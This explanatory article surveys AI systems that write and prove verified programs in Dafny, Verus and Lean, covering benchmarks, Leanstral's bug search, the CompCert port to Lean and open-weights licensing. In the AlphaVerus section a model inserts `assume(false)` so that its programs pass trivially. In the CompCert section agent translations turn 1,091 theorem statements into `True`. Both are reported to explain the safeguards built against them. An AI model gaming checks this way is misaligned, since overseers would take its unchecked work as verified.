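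Without the second invariant, the method would run as before, but Dafny would reject it. After a loop, Dafny can use only what the invariants state, and nothing else would connect m to the elements. Finding the right invariants is much of the work. *AxDafny* (2026) points out that most public Dafny benchmarks test AI systems on supplying such hints rather than on writing programs. In *DafnyPro* (2026), Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 a library of general proof strategies, removed unnecessary invariants, and checked that the model hadn't changed the program. The model's score on one such benchmark, DafnyBench, rose from 70% to 86%.

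A Verus program has the same parts, which *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) lists as executable Rust, specifications and proof hints. Verus also requires a proof that arithmetic never overflows, because Rust's integers, unlike Dafny's `int`, have a largest value.

The second way is to write the program in Lean or translate it into Lean, then prove theorems about it. This usually takes more work than adding invariants, because the prover has to find the proof steps or a tactic that finds them. But failed proofs are easier to repair, and checking a proof relies on Lean's small kernel instead of a large solver.

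*AlgoVeri* (2026) poses the same 77 classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, so results can be compared across the three languages. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. The solver used by Dafny and Verus made the task easier for a model with no special training and little harness.

### AlphaVerus and the shortage of examples

In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) tried to get a model to write Rust verified with Verus, despite having almost no examples for it to learn from. They counted fewer than ten public repositories with Verus code. Dafny had been around for over a decade, so they had the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B translate 562 Dafny programs into Verus. They used each successful translation as an example in later prompts, without changing the model's weights.

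If no translation passed, the system searched through possible repairs and ranked them by what Verus reported:

$$s = \frac{n_{\text{verified}} - \alpha\, n_{\text{errors}} - \beta\, n_{\text{warnings}}}{n_{\text{verified}} + n_{\text{unverified}}}$$

The verified and unverified functions are those in the candidate program, and α and β set the penalties. If α is 0.5, a program with two verified functions, one unverified function and one error scores (2 − 0.5)/3 = 0.5. It would score 1 if all three functions passed without errors. The search spent more of its budget on candidates with higher scores.

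The model also translated the specifications, so it could make its own task easier. Verus has a debugging command, `assume(false)`, which makes any program pass. When Aggarwal and colleagues switched off their filters, the model used this command in one program. That program then became an example, and the model was soon using the command everywhere.

The full system searches for such commands and compares each translation with the original. It also prompts a model to satisfy each new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If the trivial program passes, the specification is too weak and the system discards the translation.

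This produced 247 usable translations. With these as examples and 256 attempts at each problem, Llama wrote verified programs for 32.9% of 85 functions from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and 65.7% of 78 programs from MBPP, a simpler set. Without AlphaVerus, the same model reached 11.8% and 26.9%. The examples also raised OpenAI's GPT-4o from 27.1% to 37.7% on HumanEval without further training.

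These results date from 2024, and newer models can verify parts of real systems. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 proved 87% of the 460 system-software tasks whose original proofs use helper lemmas. *KVerus* (2026) reports a lower rate of 51.0% on tasks that depend on a whole repository. Its AI-generated proofs covered 23 previously unverified functions in CortenMM, part of the Asterinas operating-system project.

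### What counts as solving VERINA

Among the Lean benchmarks for code, AI companies have mostly reported scores on VERINA. To test proving alone, they give the system a program C, a precondition P and a postcondition Q, and ask for a proof of

$$\forall x,\; P(x) \rightarrow Q(x, C(x)).$$

In words, whenever an input x meets the precondition, the program's output meets the postcondition.

Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 statements and refuted another 23, according to Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*. Shanker (2025) announced the result on the Lean community's forum on 3 December, in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*. The 96.8% includes refutations, and the score for proofs alone is 84.7%.

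One refuted statement concerns a program that selects the k most frequent numbers in a list. With k = 2 and the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4, the answer should contain 4 and 1, which both occur twice. The postcondition also requires tied numbers to appear in the order in which they first occur, and the program doesn't guarantee this. Harmonic first presents the example as a bug in the algorithm and later says that the postcondition is wrong. The refutation itself only establishes that program and specification disagree, so a person has to decide which of them to change. (Aristotle's proof used native evaluation, which strict checkers reject, but anyone can check a list of five numbers by hand.)

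In May, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* (2026) reported that Aleph had since reached 100% on VERINA and that the benchmark's developers had confirmed the result. The company doesn't report proofs and refutations separately. Unless somebody had corrected the 23 false statements in the meantime, at least 23 of Aleph's solutions must have been refutations too.

On VeriSoftBench, whose tasks come from existing verification projects, the company reported scores of 94% for Aleph and 69% for Aristotle. Aleph has also contributed 27 sets of changes, with more than 12,000 lines of proof, to ArkLib, a Lean library for cryptographic proofs that the Ethereum Foundation supports. These contributions are better evidence of practical use than a perfect score on short exercises.

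### Goedel-Code-Prover's hierarchical search

Li and colleagues published Goedel-Code-Prover in March 2026, the same month as Leanstral. It is an open model trained specifically for proofs about programs. It has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than Leanstral's total but slightly more than Leanstral's active parameters.

The system repeatedly splits a theorem into lemmas and uses a numerical score to judge whether each split helped. In the main example, a program must find the only number in a list that occurs once, where every other number occurs twice. Given 4, 1, 4, it should return 1.

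For each split, the model must first prove that the lemmas together imply the theorem, and Lean checks this proof. Because a false lemma can imply anything, a tool called quickcheck also tests each lemma on random inputs. A single counterexample eliminates the whole split.

A split that survives gets a score for how much simpler the lemmas are than the theorem G. The difficulty d of a statement is the number of operators in it, such as "and", "for all" or a function on lists. For lemmas L₁ to Lₖ, the score is

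$$S = 1 - \frac{T \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{d(L_i)/T}}{d(G)},$$

or 0 if this is negative, where T is a constant. The theorem in the example has 18 operators, and one split gives lemmas with 7 and 8. If T is 1, the top of the fraction is about 8.3 and the score is about 0.54. The top is always at least as large as the difficulty of the hardest lemma. A split that left a lemma with 17 operators would score less than 0.06, however easy the other lemmas were.

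Li and colleagues also used this score as the reward when they trained the model to split theorems into lemmas. The score can distinguish a good plan from a bad one before anyone has proved the lemmas, which a reward for finished proofs cannot do.

When the system works on a new theorem, it always splits the remaining goal with the most operators. It stops splitting after 128 rounds or when another split would leave more than 32 open lemmas. The model then writes a proof of each lemma and revises it using Lean's error messages. In the example, the finished proof had six lemmas and more than 130 lines.

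Goedel-Code-Prover proved 68.8% of VERINA, 54.0% of CLEVER and 62.3% of AlgoVeri's Lean tasks. It also refuted 23 statements in VERINA, 10 in CLEVER and 14 in AlgoVeri. CLEVER has 161 problems whose specifications are meant to rule out trivial solutions.

The CLEVER and AlgoVeri benchmarks come without programs, so Li and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write them and then checked the results by hand. Some tasks in both benchmarks were still refuted. Random testing found counterexamples for 14 of AlgoVeri's 77 tasks, almost a fifth, so the people checking had missed an error in either the program or the specification in each.

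Most of the improvement came from splitting statements before proving them. On VERINA, Gemini 3 Flash proved 19.6% of the statements when it wrote whole proofs and 54.4% when GPT-5.2 Pro split them first. Using the trained 8-billion-parameter model to both split and prove gave 68.8%, and reinforcement learning contributed only 2.7 points of that. The model needed many runs, proving 29.1% with one and 68.8% with 32. Its lead over the mathematical provers therefore comes partly from a larger search, as the researchers acknowledge.

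Goedel-Code-Prover's 62.3% in Lean is well above Gemini 3 Flash's 40.3% in Dafny. But the comparison favors Lean, because AlgoVeri is a benchmark for writing verified programs and Goedel-Code-Prover started from finished programs.

Stronger general models may need less of this structure. In *WybeCoder*, a Meta project on programs with loops and changing variables, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 62.1% of a 161-problem set by revising its work step by step and 57.8% by splitting goals. The first method scored higher partly because only it could also refute statements. Claude Code certified 87.5% of the programs in CLEVER against correct specifications, according to *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*.

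### Leanstral 1.5's search for bugs

All of these benchmarks supply a specification. Mistral's July experiment did without one and ran Leanstral 1.5 on 57 Rust repositories.

First, Aeneas translated the Rust code into Lean. Rust's type system restricts how parts of a program can share and change data. According to Lean's account of the tool, Aeneas relies on these rules to replace changes in memory with pure functions, which return an updated value instead of modifying the old one, so the proofs for many programs don't have to deal with memory. A translated function returns `ok` with a value, `fail` if the Rust program would crash, or `div` if it would run forever.

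Next, Leanstral read the translated code, guessed what the programmer had intended, and wrote properties that the code should have. It made up to four attempts to prove each property. If all four failed, it made up to four attempts to prove that property's negation.

Failing to prove a property is weak evidence of a bug, but proving its negation establishes that the translated program violates the property. If both attempts fail, the property remains undecided. Mistral doesn't report how many properties were left undecided, so nobody can estimate how many bugs the search missed.

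The pipeline flagged 47 violations. Eleven pointed to genuine bugs, and five of those had not been reported on GitHub before. A developer checking every violation would read about four reports for each genuine bug and about nine for each previously unreported one.

Mistral doesn't explain the other 36. If the pipeline flagged a property only after proving its negation, the Lean code did violate all 36, so the fault is most likely in the properties. Leanstral's properties probably required behavior that the programmer had never guaranteed. A mistake in the translation is also possible.

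*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a function in the cryptography library Plonky3 that subtracts a final height from a current height. Both are unsigned integers, so the subtraction fails if the current height is 3 and the final height is 5. One of the theorems the paper discusses therefore assumes that the current height is larger. A model that saw only the function might expect it to return a value for all inputs, and could then refute that expectation with 3 and 5. The refutation would be correct, but there would be no bug unless another part of the library called the function with such numbers.

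### The overflow in varinteger

Mistral describes one of the genuine bugs in detail. It is in varinteger, a library that stores integers compactly. The library uses zigzag encoding, which turns signed numbers into unsigned ones by alternating between positive and negative:

| Signed number | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded as | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

To decode an even number v, a program divides it by 2. For an odd number, the usual formula is

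$$-\frac{v + 1}{2},$$

so 3 becomes −2. The largest unsigned 64-bit number, 2⁶⁴ − 1, is odd and should become −2⁶³. But the program calculates v + 1 first, and 2⁶⁴ doesn't fit into 64 bits. In a debug build, Rust stops the program with an error. In a release build, the sum silently starts again from 0, and the formula gives 0 instead of −2⁶³.

Aeneas translates the addition as an operation on 64-bit numbers that can return `fail`, so this one input refutes the claim that the function always returns a value. A proof about ordinary whole numbers would not have revealed the bug, because the formula is correct for them. A simple repair is to round v/2 down, change its sign and subtract 1, which gives the same answers without the overflow.

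Mistral says that testing and fuzzing would typically miss such a case. That is true of purely random inputs, since 100 million of them would have less than one chance in 100 billion of including the number that triggers the bug. But programmers often test the largest and smallest possible values, and one such test would have exposed this bug. The advantage of Leanstral's method is that nobody had to think of the test. Mistral didn't run a fuzzer or another model on the same repositories, so the experiment doesn't show whether Leanstral is better at finding such bugs than the alternatives.

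### The division of labour in a cryptography project

Klaus and colleagues at the company Runtime Verification used Aristotle and Aleph on code where the specifications mattered more. Their project for the Ethereum Foundation covered eight pieces of Rust code from systems that produce cryptographic proofs of a computation. A mistake in this code can invalidate every proof the system produces. They translated the code with Aeneas or a similar tool, Hax.

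The Plonky3 function with the two heights computes how far one round of a protocol may shrink a problem. It returns the smallest of three numbers: the distance to the final height, the distance to the next input (if there is one) and a fixed maximum. If the current height is 20, the final height is 5, the next input is at 18 and the maximum is 4, the function returns 2, the smallest of 15, 2 and 4.

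In February 2026, Aleph proved two theorems about the program that had been left unproved and marked `sorry`. The first is that the result never exceeds the maximum. Aleph proved a small lemma about the program's last step, which returns a if a < b and b otherwise. The returned value is therefore at most b, which is the maximum. Aleph also identified the theorem's assumption about the heights as unnecessary.

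The second theorem is that the result never exceeds the distance to the final height. This one does need the assumption, because the subtraction could fail without it. The formal statement covers only calls without a next input, so the description in words slightly overstates what Aleph proved, although the claim is also true when there is a next input.

The researchers document only these two proofs as closed by AI, and neither came from Aristotle. They also tried the provers informally on related lemmas. In their experience, AI reliably handled branches in the code, simple inequalities and the routine unfolding of translated programs. People wrote the specifications, found the loop invariants and chose which assumptions to make about outside components. They also had to get tools that required different versions of Lean to run together, and to prove by hand that a step in the Rust code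 matched the corresponding operation on polynomials in ArkLib.

Two theorems are too few to show what AI provers could do even in early 2026. By autumn, AI systems were also finding loop invariants, a task previously left to people.

### EasyProver and the AEGIS test

EasyProver, the Amazon harness that nearly completed PutnamBench with Claude Fable 5, assigns a proof to a growing group of agents. Any agent can start others to try a different strategy or prove a lemma. Each new agent begins with an empty conversation and its own copy of the project. When it finishes, it returns only its result, such as a proved lemma or a counterexample. The agent that started it can use this result immediately, while the others continue.

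This keeps failed attempts out of the main conversation. Another tool does the same for single steps by trying many tactics on a goal at once and returning only one that works. In an example from Ganguly and colleagues, the returned tactic was about 30 tokens long, while the records of all the attempts came to about 30,000.

Aristotle uses a formula to choose the next branch of its search, but in EasyProver the language model makes that choice after reading the results. Up to 64 subagents can run at once in one process. They send their Lean code to servers that have already loaded Mathlib, so a check takes about 0.2 seconds instead of the tens of seconds needed to load the library. The agents can't change the theorem's statement, and Comparator checks the final file.

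The next table gives the share of statements that each system proved or refuted:

| System | VERINA | CLEVER | AlgoVeri | NTP4VC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle (December 2025) | 96.8% | – | – | – |
| Goedel-Code-Prover (March 2026) | 81% | 60% | 81% | – |
| Aleph (May 2026) | 100% | – | – | – |
| EasyProver (autumn 2026) | 100% | 79.0% | 100% | 99.5% |

EasyProver's CLEVER score covers only the 143 tasks that worked in a recent version of Lean. NTP4VC contains 600 verification conditions from industrial software, the kind of formula that a tool like Dafny would send to a solver. Earlier provers had proved at most 3% of them with eight attempts. EasyProver proved 588 and refuted 9.

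Since these benchmarks had become too easy, Ganguly and colleagues built AEGIS. An agent wrote Rust solutions to exercises from the website LeetCode, and Aeneas translated them into Lean. The researchers kept a program only if it passed its tests and the Rust and Lean versions gave the same outputs. This left usable programs for 2,045 of the 2,356 exercises. Another agent then wrote 11,533 possible specifications, and the team drew a sample of 2,000.

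Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 statements, or 52.7%. It did best on statements about edge cases, at 84.1%, and worst on explicit contracts, at 31.0%.

The difficulty comes largely from details that a program written by hand in Lean would not have. One Rust function sorts the numbers in even positions of a list upwards and those in odd positions downwards, counting positions from 0, so that 4, 1, 2, 3 becomes 2, 3, 4, 1. The source has 67 lines, and Aeneas turned it into 281 lines of Lean with six loops. EasyProver needed a 336-line file to prove only that the function finishes without an error and returns a list as long as the original, not that it sorts the numbers correctly.

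To prove this, EasyProver had to show that no loop ever reads past the end of a list. The function first copies the numbers into two lists, one for even and one for odd positions. After i numbers, these have lengths

$$\left\lfloor \frac{i+1}{2} \right\rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{i}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. This is a loop invariant, which the AI found by itself. It failed on a similar theorem about a merge sort with eight loops.

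The 52.7% figure may understate EasyProver's ability. The 943 unresolved statements could include false ones, because random testing had removed only the false statements with easily found counterexamples. EasyProver might also have proved more with more time. Still, Leanstral's bug search used the same kind of translation and allowed only four attempts at each property, so it probably left many true properties unproved. Nobody has yet published AEGIS results for Leanstral or any other prover.

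### A verified compiler moves to Lean

*CompCert4Lean*, the largest of these projects, used general coding agents instead of a model trained to prove theorems. The agents translated 149,038 lines of CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves like the source program, and its smaller first version took about three person-years.

The main theorem is that if the compiler turns a C program into an assembly program, every observable behavior of the assembly program is one the C program allows. The guarantee doesn't apply once the C program does something that the rules of C leave undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The proof depends on thousands of smaller results about the individual stages of the compiler.

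The team had the agents translate all the definitions and theorem statements first and leave most proofs for later. Other agents then compared the translations with the Rocq originals. The first comparison found 1,091 theorems whose statement had become simply `True`. Lean accepts such a theorem, and its proof is a single word:

```lean
theorem compiler_stage_correct : True := trivial
```

The code had compiled without errors, but if the team had moved straight on to the proofs, the agents could have proved over a thousand meaningless theorems and built others on top of them. After further rounds of review, the agents reconstructed the remaining proofs, completing all 4,908 recorded proofs using only Lean's three standard axioms.

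No theorem shows that the Lean version matches the Rocq version. As evidence that it does, the team compiled 18,807 programs with both and found identical intermediate code after each of the nine stages they compared. Like CompCert's original proof, this one leaves out the parser, assembler and linker.

Once the compiler was in Lean, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours each on the Lean and Rocq versions to make the compiled programs run faster. Compared with the original CompCert, running time on a set of small programs fell by 11.7% with the Lean version and 2.3% with the Rocq version. The correctness theorem still held for both. The agent completed 106 candidate versions in Lean and 40 in Rocq, but with only one run in each language, the differences could be due to chance.

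Changing a program that already works has an important advantage, because the old version can serve as the specification. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, asked agents for a faster function f′ together with a proof that

$$\forall x,\; f(x) = f'(x).$$

The agents succeeded on 156 of VERINA's 189 programs. Half of the programs became less than 12% faster, but some became much faster because of a better algorithm. In 17 larger applications that agents had translated into Lean, proved changes sped up 47 of 51 test scenarios. The average speedup across all 51 was 12%.

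Nobody has to write a specification to prove that a rewrite is equivalent to the original, and a function like n + k could never pass as a faster `maximum`. But the rewrite must also reproduce every mistake in the original. A rewrite of varinteger's decoding function, for example, would also have to fail on 2⁶⁴ − 1.

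## What open weights under Apache 2.0 change

By autumn 2026, most of the best results in mathematics and software verification came from closed, paid systems. Leanstral's main remaining advantage was that anyone could download it. The value of that depends on the licence and on whether a prover's openness matters when Lean checks every proof.

### What the licence allows

Mistral released both versions of Leanstral under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) gives everyone a free, permanent and irrevocable right to copy, modify, publish and sell a work. If Mistral takes the files offline, people who already have them can still use and share them.

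Users also receive a licence to any Mistral patents that the released work necessarily infringes. Anyone who goes to court claiming that the work infringes a patent loses this patent licence.

Only people who pass the model on have to meet the licence's conditions. They have to include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. They may put different terms on their own changes, so a company could fine-tune Leanstral and sell access to the result without releasing its weights. The company could name Mistral as the model's source but would get no other right to the brand. Mistral gives no warranty, so the user bears the loss if something goes wrong.

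Copyright may not cover model weights. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* leaves that question to the courts. If it doesn't, people may not need a licence to copy the weights, but explicit permission still helps a company that would rather not test the question in court.

Leanstral's licence probably didn't set it apart from other open provers. Goedel-Prover-V2 also uses Apache 2.0. Meituan released LongCat-Flash-Prover under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive but has no explicit patent grant. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 uses DeepSeek's own, more restrictive model licence, which allows commercial use but prohibits some applications, including military ones. Licences sometimes differ between sizes of the same model, so anyone building a product on a prover such as Kimina-Prover or Goedel-Code-Prover should check the terms of the exact version.

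### Open weights and open source

Apache 2.0 applies to whatever a developer publishes under it and doesn't require them to publish anything more. A software company can release a compiled program under it and keep the source code private. Similarly, people can run and even adjust a model's weights without knowing how the developer produced them.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, wrote a separate definition for AI. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and that they have what they need to modify it. That includes the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The same requirements apply to anything described as "open source weights".

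Leanstral meets only some of them:

| Part | Required by the definition | Status for Leanstral |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | yes | released |
| Code for running the model | yes | public |
| Harness (Vibe) | yes, for the agent as a whole | public |
| Benchmark (FLTEval) | evaluation code, if used in development | released in July 2026 |
| Checker used in training | yes, as part of the training code | SafeVerify is public, but Mistral announced no release of its own version |
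| Other training code | yes | withheld |
| Detailed description of the training data | yes | withheld |

Mistral AI says on its help pages that it keeps datasets and training methods private, even for its open models, to protect its intellectual property and maintain quality. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* found no information about how the company acquires its data.

The definition doesn't require developers to publish all their training data. A hospital could describe its patient records without releasing them. Mistral could therefore come much closer to meeting the definition without releasing its data. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, OLMo and Pythia passed, but Mistral's earlier model Mixtral did not. Mixtral also had an Apache 2.0 licence, so it presumably failed because of the missing components.

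EU law sets an easier test for open source than the Open Source Initiative does. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), open-source models are exempt from both duties if anyone may access, use, modify and redistribute them for free, and if the weights and basic information about architecture and use are public. The developer may still sell optional services alongside the model. Leanstral seems to meet these conditions, so it can be open-source under EU law while falling short of the Initiative's definition.

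The exemption has limits. Developers still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training content, as Mistral did for a small general model in Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", a category that normally starts at 10²⁵ training operations. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter for each training token. On that estimate, Leanstral would reach the threshold after

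$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 6.5 \times 10^{9}} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{14}$$

tokens, or about 260 trillion, which is implausibly many for a model of this kind. The threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at all is a hundred times lower. Leanstral may well exceed that one, although a model that is specialized enough can fall outside the rules. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

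### Does it matter who wrote a checked proof?

There is a simple argument that a prover's openness adds little to the trustworthiness of its proofs:

1. Whether Lean accepts a proof depends on the statement, the proof and the permitted axioms, and not on who or what wrote them.
2. Anyone who has the files can repeat the check on their own machine with free software.
3. Once the check has succeeded, facts about the prover give no further reason to believe the theorem.
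4. Publishing a prover's weights therefore doesn't make its finished proofs more trustworthy.

The first premise holds only if the kernel is sound. Until the Lean team fixed the bug behind the false Collatz proof, a file from a hostile author deserved more suspicion than one from a student. Open weights would have helped very little, because nobody can tell from a model's 119 billion weights whether it will look for kernel bugs. Checking proofs with several independent kernels is much better protection.

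The second premise fails if the developer reports a result but keeps the proof private. It can also fail when a proof is too large for an ordinary computer to check, as Anthropic's Fermat proof was. In both cases, the remedy is to publish the proof and make it easier to check. AxiomProver's Putnam solutions are as trustworthy as Project Numina's, even though the public can download part of Numina-Lean-Agent but has no access to AxiomProver.

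With these two qualifications, the argument works for a theorem whose statement people already understand, but not for claims about the prover itself. Lean can't confirm a score of 43.2 on FLTEval unless the developer also publishes the proofs behind it. Outsiders need to run the model to test such a score independently.

### Specifications that the model writes

The argument also weakens when the model writes the specification, which Lean can't compare with what the user wanted.

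The model card for Leanstral 1.5 contains a small example. In a sample answer, the model defines the permitted moves of a counter. With the names changed, the definition is:

```lean
-- a counter that can only go up by 1
inductive Step : Nat → Nat → Prop
  | up     : ∀ s, Step s (s + 1)
  | double : ∀ s, Step s (2 * s)
  | stay   : Step 0 0
```

The comment describes a counter that rises by 1, but the definition also lets it jump from 3 to 6 or stay at 0. Lean ignores comments, so it accepts the definition. Trying to prove that every move adds exactly 1 would reveal the mistake, since 3 to 6 is a counterexample. A weaker theorem, that the counter never goes down, could be proved despite the mistake.

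The model then offers a simpler version with only the first rule and states that 0 leads to every positive number, which it calls trivial to prove. But a single move from 0 leads only to 1, so the claim is false for 2. Lean would reject any proof of this claim, but it doesn't catch the other mistake in the same answer. Mistral AI's prompt was vague and the model had no tools for this answer, so the example doesn't show how often Leanstral makes such mistakes.

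How often a model makes them does matter here. Suppose that a fraction f of its specifications are faulty, and that a reviewer catches a fraction c of the faulty ones and accepts all the good ones. The share of accepted specifications that are faulty is

$$\frac{f(1-c)}{1-fc}.$$

If the reviewer catches 80% of the faults, about 1% of accepted specifications are faulty when the model gets 5% wrong, and about 8% when it gets 30% wrong. Lean reviews the proofs and catches practically every fault, so almost no accepted proofs are faulty even if the model is usually wrong. So a prover's quality affects trust in its specifications but not in its finished proofs.

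Most of the violations Leanstral found in Rust code did not point to real bugs, which is some reason for caution. That proportion isn't an estimate of f, because it leaves out properties that held or remained undecided.

Open weights help somewhat with this problem. A company can have Leanstral write several hundred specifications for its own kind of code, review them and estimate f, knowing that the model won't change afterwards. It could do the same with a rented model, but would have to start again whenever the provider replaced it. The training data might explain why a model writes weak specifications, but Mistral withholds it. Reading and testing each specification raises c, which helps with every model, open or closed.

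### Confidential code

Open weights most obviously benefit a company that can't send its code to an outside supplier. The easiest way to use Leanstral in March was the free endpoint, whose model name began with "labs". *Labs Models Training Opt-Out Carve-Out*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes Mistral's commercial terms of May 2026 for models with such names. Mistral could train on whatever a customer sent to these models, and on the answers, unless the customer had activated zero data retention. An opt-out chosen for other Mistral products didn't cover them. This is consistent with Mistral's stated aim of collecting usage data through the endpoint.

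Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* (2026) restricted consumers further by reserving "labs" models for professional use. A hobbyist in Europe could therefore download Leanstral and run it freely, but could not use the endpoint under those terms. Such terms also change, while the Apache licence on a downloaded copy stays the same. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), Mistral revised its commercial terms in August and again in September.

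Someone who runs Leanstral on their own server adds a short configuration file to Vibe with the server's address, and their code no longer goes to Mistral. Other tools can still leak information. If a Mathlib search tool queries an outside website, it sends a description of the current goal, so a company with strict requirements has to run that search locally or turn it off.

Companies can also protect confidential code without open weights. Harmonic can arrange for them to run Aristotle on their own premises, and some suppliers agree not to keep customer data. These arrangements require a contract, and the customer has to trust the supplier to honour it. Open weights can be downloaded without negotiation, which matters particularly to small companies and university groups.

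### What it takes to run the model

According to Mistral AI's *Leanstral 2603* (2026), anyone running the model locally at its March release needed a modified version of vLLM, the program that serves it. The changes were due to reach the standard version within a week or two.

Machines smaller than Mistral's four-processor setup can also run Leanstral. In *New MoE, perfect fit for DGX Spark?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, users discussed running the March model on the DGX Spark, a desktop computer for AI. One reported that the uncompressed model needed two DGX Sparks. In *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B BF16*, sahilchachra recommends a separate compressed version of Leanstral 1.5 for people with a single graphics processor.

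SEBK4C's *LEANSTRAL-WHITEDWARF* is a more informative experiment. It shrinks Leanstral 1.5 from about 119 gigabytes to 47, or roughly 3.2 bits per parameter. The smaller model runs on a computer with two consumer graphics cards by keeping the experts in ordinary memory and the rest of the model on the cards. This works fairly well because most experts aren't used for any given token.

Compression made the model weaker. On 120 miniF2F problems, with four attempts each, the original solved 38 and the compressed version solved 29. With so few problems, the size of the loss is uncertain. Both scores are far below the 100% that Mistral reported for the benchmark, probably because Mistral allowed much longer attempts. SEBK4C describes the model as an early checkpoint, so a later version may do better.

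Seven other compression recipes failed completely on real Lean code but still produced coherent everyday English, so a user would not have noticed the problem in a short conversation. But even a badly compressed model can't make Lean accept a false theorem, so the damage is lost time and missing proofs. In this respect, a prover is safer to compress than a model that writes legal advice.

Speed is a bigger limitation. The compressed model produces about 33 tokens per second. If it had to generate all 2.7 million tokens of the AVL-tree proof one after another, it would need

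$$\frac{2{,}700{,}000}{33} \approx 82{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or almost 23 hours. Eight attempts at a PutnamBench problem, each with Mistral's maximum of 4 million tokens, would take about eleven days. A home computer is thus suitable for small repairs but not for repeating Mistral's best results.

### Rerunning results after an endpoint closes

When Mistral shut down the March model's endpoint in June, researchers who had been testing Leanstral could download the weights and continue, and critics could repeat their tests. If the weights had not been public, the shutdown would have ended all outside research on the model.

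Open weights matter for measurements rather than for finished proofs, which don't need the model that wrote them. Testing whether a new harness beats an old one requires running both with the same model.

Repeating Mistral's tests exactly requires the same weights, the same versions of Vibe, Lean and Mathlib, and the same server settings. Outsiders can check Mistral's scores this way, but without a list of the training data they can't tell whether that data included some of the answers.

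A frozen model also becomes less useful over time, because Mathlib's contributors rename lemmas and reorganize files, and the model was trained only on the earlier names. Search tools partly compensate for this, but updating the model itself requires further training.

### Fine-tuning and training on proofs

Ganesh more than doubled Leanstral 1.5's success rate at translating theorems and proofs by training it further and adapting its harness. Customers of a closed prover can at most adapt its harness, unless the provider offers fine-tuning. Mistral offers it for some models, but under its consumer terms, customers lose access to their fine-tuned models when their account ends, whereas users who fine-tune downloaded weights can keep the result.

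This freedom is expensive to use in full. Ordinary training with the popular Adam method keeps roughly 16 bytes in memory for each parameter, because it stores the gradient and other running values along with the weight. For Leanstral that comes to

$$119 \times 10^{9} \times 16 \approx 1{,}900 \text{ gigabytes},$$

about sixteen times the size of the Leanstral 1.5 weights. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need far less. The published weights are also a rounded, 8-bit version, according to sahilchachra, so outsiders don't start from exactly the same point as Mistral's own engineers.

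European fine-tuners are unlikely to become the legal provider of a new general-purpose model. The European Commission usually sets the threshold at a third of the original model's training compute, or a third of 10²³ operations if the fine-tuner can't find out or estimate that compute. By the estimate above, the fallback threshold corresponds to about 850 billion training tokens for Leanstral, far more than a company would use to teach it a codebase.

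People can also train a different model, such as a smaller prover, on the Leanstral proofs that Lean accepts. The Apache licence does not restrict what they do with a model's output.

Closed providers often prohibit using their models' outputs to train competing models, as Harmonic does with Aristotle's proofs. This is a disadvantage for an academic group that builds provers, but it depends more on a company's terms than on whether the weights are open. Mistral's consumer terms restricted only the use of images to train rival image generators, so users of its language models faced no such restriction on text, even on Mistral's servers.

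### Who uses it

The public evidence of use is thin. It consists mainly of modified copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face:

| Model | Version of | Downloads in a month |
|---|---|---|
| *LEANSTRAL-WHITEDWARF* | Leanstral 1.5 | 828 |
| mvid's 3-bit version | Leanstral (March) | 56 |
| mvid's 5-bit version | Leanstral (March) | 43 |
| Mistral Small 4 | the general sibling | about 81,300 |

The two small figures come from mvid's page and from *Leanstral-2603-MLX-5bit*, both for versions that run on Apple computers. The last row is from Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4*. The numbers are only a rough guide to scale, because they are from different months and one person can download a model many times. Still, the general model had about a hundred times as many downloads as the most downloaded of these Leanstral versions.

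Other people have worked on the software around the model. *Leanstral-RotorQuant*, for instance, compresses the temporary memory that the model builds up as it reads a long text, without changing the weights, which helps with proofs that fill most of the context window. All these projects exist because the licence lets people republish modified versions without asking Mistral.

Such copies show that hobbyists and engineers were interested, but not that anyone relies on Leanstral at work. Ganesh's paper is the clearest research use. Named companies or large Lean projects that depend on the model are hard to find. Some may use it without disclosing it, particularly those that chose it for confidentiality.

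### The case for renting a stronger model

Most users would probably be better off with an open harness and a rented frontier model, which is roughly how Numina-Lean-Agent already worked. If Lean checks a proof the same way whichever prover wrote it, users don't need to accept a weaker prover for the sake of openness. The statement, the finished proof and the checker should be open and under the user's control.

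Stronger models probably also write better specifications, judging by their skill at proofs. A user who has a stronger rented model write both the specification and the proof may have less to correct, even though the model is closed.

Renting is often cheaper too. Suppose a team rents a server with four graphics processors at $3 per processor per hour and keeps it running for a month. The bill is

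$$4 \times \$3 \times 24 \times 30 = \$8{,}640.$$

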